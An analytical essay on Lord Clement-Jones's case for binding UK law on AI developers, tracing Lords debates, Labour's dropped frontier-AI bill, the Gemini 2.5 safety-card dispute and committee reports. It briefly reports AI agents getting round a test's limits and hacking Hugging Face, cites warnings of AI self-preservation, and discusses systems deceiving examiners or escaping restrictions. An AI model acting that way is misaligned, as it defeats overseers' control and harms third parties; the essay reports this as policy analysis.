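Clement-Jones wants Parliament to put legal duties on the companies that develop AI as well as on the organisations that use it. He first made an economic argument, that clear rules would help businesses and reassure their customers. Most recently, he has argued that people could lose control of machines more intelligent than themselves. The two arguments call for somewhat different laws, and ministers have answered the economic one more fully than the one about losing control.

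### Certainty for business, trust for the public

Backing Lord Holmes's bill in March 2024, Clement-Jones told the Lords that business needs "clarity, certainty and consistency" to develop and adopt AI. He also said the public would trust the technology only if regulation reduced its risks, according to Parallel Parliament. In a June 2025 New Statesman article, *AI regulation does not stifle innovation*, he added that many organisations hold back because they are unsure about liability, ethical limits and public acceptance.

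The point about liability is good. A hospital that doesn't know whether it or its supplier would have to compensate a misdiagnosed patient has a reason to wait, and a statute could settle the question. But the need for certainty is a reason to make rules clear rather than strict, and ministers could also provide certainty by ruling out a bill. Promising a bill and then not publishing it, as Labour has done, is probably worse for planning than either passing one or ruling one out.

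His evidence on trust is weaker. In January 2026 he predicted that AI adoption "will stall" without public confidence in human control. In June he cited a finding by the Ada Lovelace Institute, which researches AI's effects on society, that 89% of the public support an independent AI regulator with enforcement powers (Hansard, 2026). That shows people want a regulator, but not that they avoid AI because there isn't one. Lord Ranger, who co-founded an AI business group, told the House that same month that thousands of AI businesses had started up in Britain over the previous few years, so adoption doesn't appear to have stalled so far.

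### The scheme of March 2024

Clement-Jones took his preferred design for regulation from an interim report by the Commons science committee. Some rules would apply across the economy and grow stricter with the risk, while sectors such as financial services would have additional rules. Both developers and adopters would have duties. Common standards would govern how they assessed risks, audited their systems and monitored them afterwards. People harmed by AI could seek redress.

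If an employer used a program to reject job applications, Clement-Jones's scheme would require the developer to assess the program for bias and the employer to monitor how it treated real applicants. Rejected applicants would have somewhere to complain. He thought Holmes's bill was "a really good start" because it would have created an authority to look for gaps between the existing regulators.

His scheme combined binding rules at home with international standards that other governments could leave voluntary. He wanted countries to agree on common standards for testing, audit and ethical design so that developers could sell their products everywhere. He thought such an agreement would help investment "irrespective of the level of obligation" that each country attached to it.

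### The "free pass"

On 8 January 2026 Lord Leong defended regulating AI at the point of use, citing data protection and equality law, which already protect people when AI helps decide who gets a job or a loan. Shortly before the debate ended, Clement-Jones interrupted him to ask whether this approach was "giving a free pass to general AI developers".

According to Parallel Parliament's transcript, Leong replied that AI has several levels, including infrastructure, data and models, and asked, "At which level are we going to regulate?" The government was still consulting people in the field and had not yet decided.

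Choosing the level at which to regulate AI is difficult. A rule based on computing power would cover the companies that train the largest models but miss a smaller model that is unusually good at hacking. A rule about data could help authors and protect privacy but do little about dangerous abilities. But Leong was reopening a question that his party, Labour, had already answered in its 2024 election manifesto, which promised binding regulation of the companies "developing the most powerful AI models".

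"Free pass" exaggerates a little, since data protection law also applies to developers who train models on personal data. On liability, though, Clement-Jones has since gained support from a committee of both Houses. The Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), published in September, says that large technology companies have far too much freedom to pass liability on to the organisations that deploy their systems. Those organisations often have fewer resources and are less able to spot a problem. In the recruitment example, the employer might be liable for a bias it could not detect or remove.

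Ministers also argue that the Institute already improves safety without a law. Baroness Lloyd told the Lords on 4 June that Anthropic and OpenAI had strengthened their safeguards because of its findings. In the same debate Lord Young of Acton, a Conservative, said that Anthropic's decision to send its Mythos model to the Institute showed that companies have a commercial incentive to take safety seriously. Companies do have that incentive, but it isn't dependable. Anthropic withheld a later Mythos model from the Institute that September.

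Young also worried that regulation would favour established companies, which can afford compliance departments, over "scrappy upstarts". This is a reasonable objection to the broad 2024 scheme, which would have created paperwork for a small firm selling recruitment software. It is a much weaker objection to rules for frontier developers alone, because a company that can afford to train a frontier model can also afford lawyers.

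### Machines more intelligent than the regulator

Clement-Jones made his most ambitious argument on 29 January 2026, in a debate on whether countries should agree to a moratorium on superintelligent AI. He defined superintelligence as AI that surpasses human intelligence in every domain, and said many experts thought it could arrive within five to ten years. He argued that once such a system exists, nobody will be able to regulate its use, because people "will have lost the ability to control it at all". The full speech is on Parallel Parliament.

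Put that way, the argument leaves a gap between greater intelligence and loss of control. Regulators often oversee people who know much more than they do. A medicines inspector need not be a better chemist than the company's staff, because the company has to supply evidence and the inspector can keep the drug off the market. A system's greater intelligence would defeat oversight only if it could deceive its examiners or escape their restrictions. Clement-Jones cited Yoshua Bengio's warning that AI systems already show "signs of self-preservation", which suggests he had that danger in mind.

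If he is right about control, any effective rule would have to govern development, because rules on use would apply only after somebody had built the system. His own sector rules of 2024 would not help either. They could deal with a biased lending program, but a financial regulator has no authority over what an AI laboratory trains.

Three days earlier he had asked Lloyd how the government could claim to take superintelligence seriously when it hadn't even published a consultation. According to Parallel Parliament, she replied that existing regulators were already acting, citing data protection guidance from the Information Commissioner's Office and a scheme in which the medicines regulator lets companies try out AI medical devices. Both may be worthwhile, but neither has much to do with superintelligence. Leong had come closer to answering the question on 8 January, when he said that without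 a shared scientific understanding governments risked either underreacting or "overcorrecting against innovation". That is an argument for more research, but it doesn't specify what finding would be enough for ministers to act.

### From common standards to red lines

British law can't do much about a model that an American or Chinese company trains in its own country. This probably explains why Clement-Jones's proposals became more international as his concern about superintelligence grew. Hansard's *King’s Speech (4th Day) Debate* shows that in July 2024 he still spoke mainly of standards, although he now wanted Britain to make international ones mandatory for high-risk systems. By January 2026 he had joined the Global Call for AI Red Lines, which more than 300 prominent people launched at the UN General Assembly. By his account, its proposals include a ban on developing superintelligence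 until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and the public strongly supports it.

In 2023 he rejected a moratorium on AI development. His new position only partly reverses this, because the red line leaves companies free to build anything short of superintelligence. But the pause proposed in 2023 was for six months, while this prohibition has no end date and could become permanent if scientists never agreed.

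He offered the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty on chemicals that damage the ozone layer, as a precedent, and said every country had signed it within two years. In fact, the treaty took effect within two years with far fewer countries, and not every country had ratified it until 2009. It is still a good example of rivals agreeing to limit a dangerous technology during the Cold War. However, the chemical companies could sell substitutes, while an AI company pursuing superintelligence has no obvious substitute to sell. Clement-Jones himself acknowledged that the United States had rejected moratoria.

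On 23 June 2026 he asked Lloyd when Britain would ratify the Council of Europe's convention on AI, which Britain had signed nearly two years earlier. The Council of Europe is a human rights organisation separate from the EU. He also asked whether Britain should now champion "binding international obligations on AI", and said that voluntary commitments had "clearly failed" to hold governments or developers to account.

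Lloyd gave no date. According to Westminster Brief, she told him that the convention creates no new human rights obligations and lets each country decide how to implement it, including through sector regulators. Her reply was stronger than it may have sounded, because the convention binds governments, and ratifying it would not by itself give anyone in Britain the right to inspect a frontier model. That would require a different treaty or a British Act.

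On 16 July a peer asked whether Britain would follow Australia, which was adopting mandatory standards for AI. Westminster Brief's transcript does not name the speakers, but the peer was probably Clement-Jones, having declared an interest as an adviser to DLA Piper on AI regulation and policy. The minister answered that a "context-specific" approach was right for a technology with so many uses, and did not mention Australia.

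### Gemini 2.5 as a test case

On 21 July 2025, Viscount Colville of Culross, a crossbench peer, told the Lords that Google had broken a voluntary commitment. He said that Google and other companies had signed an agreement at Bletchley not to release a frontier model without a "safety card" explaining how it had been tested and by whom. Google, he said, had then released Gemini 2.5 in March 2025 without one. He asked Lord Vallance whether this added to the pressure to put safety testing "on a statutory basis".

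Vallance neither confirmed nor disputed the charge. According to Parallel Parliament, he said the Institute was testing companies' models and finding weaknesses, which let the companies build in better protection. He did not say whether testing should become a legal requirement.

Colville's account of Bletchley doesn't match the documents. The statement from the summit's testing session contains no promise about safety cards, and no company signed the Declaration, so on the Bletchley evidence alone, Google had made no such promise. He may have been thinking of the Seoul summit in May 2024, where companies made further safety commitments.

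MPs had made a better-founded complaint a year earlier. In May 2024 Greg Clark, still chair of the Commons science committee, said that Bletchley had produced an agreement that developers would submit new models to the Institute, according to Wired-Gov. Computer Weekly reported that his committee was worried by reports in Politico that the Institute had been unable to test some models before their release. The committee wanted the next government to name publicly any developer that did not submit its models. Naming developers would have needed no new law and might have worked on companies that care about their reputation.

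Even Clark's description is firmer than the session's own statement. It is hard to show that a company has broken a promise when a peer, a committee chair and the official record all describe the promise differently. This disagreement may be a better argument for legislation than the Gemini case, because an Act would have to specify exactly what a company owes, to whom and by when.

If the law had required Google to publish a model card before releasing Gemini 2.5, a regulator could have demanded the card and fined Google for its absence. Google has a large business in Britain, including its main AI laboratory, so the threat would have been credible. Publishing the card would also have been a small burden, and Google would hardly have kept the model out of Britain to avoid it. Parliament would have needed to decide whether an experimental version offered to the public counts as a release,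 since companies often start with one.

But a duty to publish would not have made the model safer or shown that the card was accurate. Colville was asking for more: statutory testing. For that, someone outside the company would have needed access to Gemini before March, a standard for judging the results, and the power to delay the release if they were bad.

### What became of the promised law

The King's Speech of July 2024 referred to legislation for the most powerful models but announced no bill. Clement-Jones hoped this was "a mere timing issue". The Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right* later described the government as drafting a bill on the public safety risks of frontier AI. In July 2025, in the exchange with Colville, Vallance was still promising a consultation and said it would be "very wrong" to rush. Six months later, Lloyd said only that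 she would keep peers informed "should and when" ministers brought a consultation forward.

The King's Speech of May 2026 did not include the promised binding regulation. It included a bill on regulating for growth, which would let businesses try out new products, including AI, in controlled "sandboxes". Clement-Jones warned on 4 June that successful trials could lead ministers to disapply existing laws permanently. He called binding regulation "a manifesto commitment abandoned without explanation".

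Lord Harper, a Conservative who opposes a single AI regulator, pressed Lloyd for the explanation at the end of that debate. According to Hansard, she said that AI has a wide range of uses and that existing regulators understand the risks in their own sectors. Both points were equally true when Labour wrote its manifesto. They explain why ministers like regulation at the point of use, but not why ministers changed their minds about frontier developers, so Clement-Jones's complaint was fair.

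By September Labour had a new prime minister, Andy Burnham, and more reason to reconsider, because in July several OpenAI agents had got round the limits of a test and hacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share models and data. Chi Onwurah, the science committee's new chair, wrote to the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, to ask whether voluntary commitments were still sufficient (House of Commons, *AI safety and ARIA governance*, 2026). On 23 September Narayan (2026) told another committee chair that the "full range of potential interventions" remained under consideration. But the government had already rejected one of them, a legal "kill switch" for dangerous AI, arguing that blocking a model in Britain would achieve little if it remained available elsewhere, according to the BBC report quoted in Slashdot's *UK Government Rejects 'Kill Switch' Idea For Dangerous AI* (2026).

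Breese (2026), in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*, described a government struggling to agree on how far its rules should go. Four days later Narayan (2026), in *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*, promised to "legislate wherever necessary" but did not commit to a frontier AI bill. He compared the present with 1833, when Britain created its first factory inspectors because earlier laws on child labour had achieved little without anyone to enforce them. The comparison supports his case for expertise, but it supports Clement-Jones's argument at least as much. The inspectors had an Act of Parliament behind them and could enter a mill whether or not its owner agreed, while the Institute has expertise but no such Act.

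MPs made much the same point on 18 November. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) lists ten gaps in Britain's AI safety arrangements, including a "lack of statutory powers for model access". The committee praises the Institute but warns that voluntary cooperation doesn't guarantee early access to models, disclosure of incidents, or action if the Institute and a company disagree about whether a model is safe. Seven of the committee's eleven members are Labour MPs, so ministers can't dismiss this as an opposition campaign.

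The other gaps include the lack of independent checks on companies' safety claims, compulsory incident reporting, protection for whistleblowers and a power to halt deployment. The committee also wants developers to have a statutory duty to prevent harm. These proposals are more detailed than anything Clement-Jones set out in his speeches, and many of them could become law separately. Requiring a company to report incidents would be far less likely to drive it away than giving officials the power to stop a launch.

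Burnham accepted several of these aims on 30 November but sought them through agreement with other countries. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) says he wants this agreement to cover human control, openness about risks, independent checks on developers and keeping AI from bad actors. He hopes to conclude a "Manchester Compact" during Britain's presidency of the G20 in 2027. According to Byrne, Burnham told MPs that independent experts might even work inside AI laboratories. The announcement includes a new cabinet committee and a cyber security bill, but no bill on frontier AI.

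On 6 December the business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, argued against a law. He said domestic legislation could not slow the most advanced AI, according to Corbett's *UK cannot pass a law to make AI risks go away* (2026). He also rejected compulsory outside testing before release. EconoTimes' *Reynolds Says Britain Relies on Sector-Based AI Oversight* (2026) reported him as saying that Britain depends on American models and should avoid measures that make them harder to get.

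This is the most serious reply any minister has given Clement-Jones. A company that had to submit a model to British officials before selling it in Britain might launch it late here, which would hurt British businesses. If many countries imposed the same test, no company could avoid it by skipping one of them, so Reynolds and Burnham may both be right. But a compact would need the agreement of the United States, where most of these companies are based. Reynolds's objection also has little bearing on incident reporting or whistleblower protection, which Parliament could require without delaying any release.
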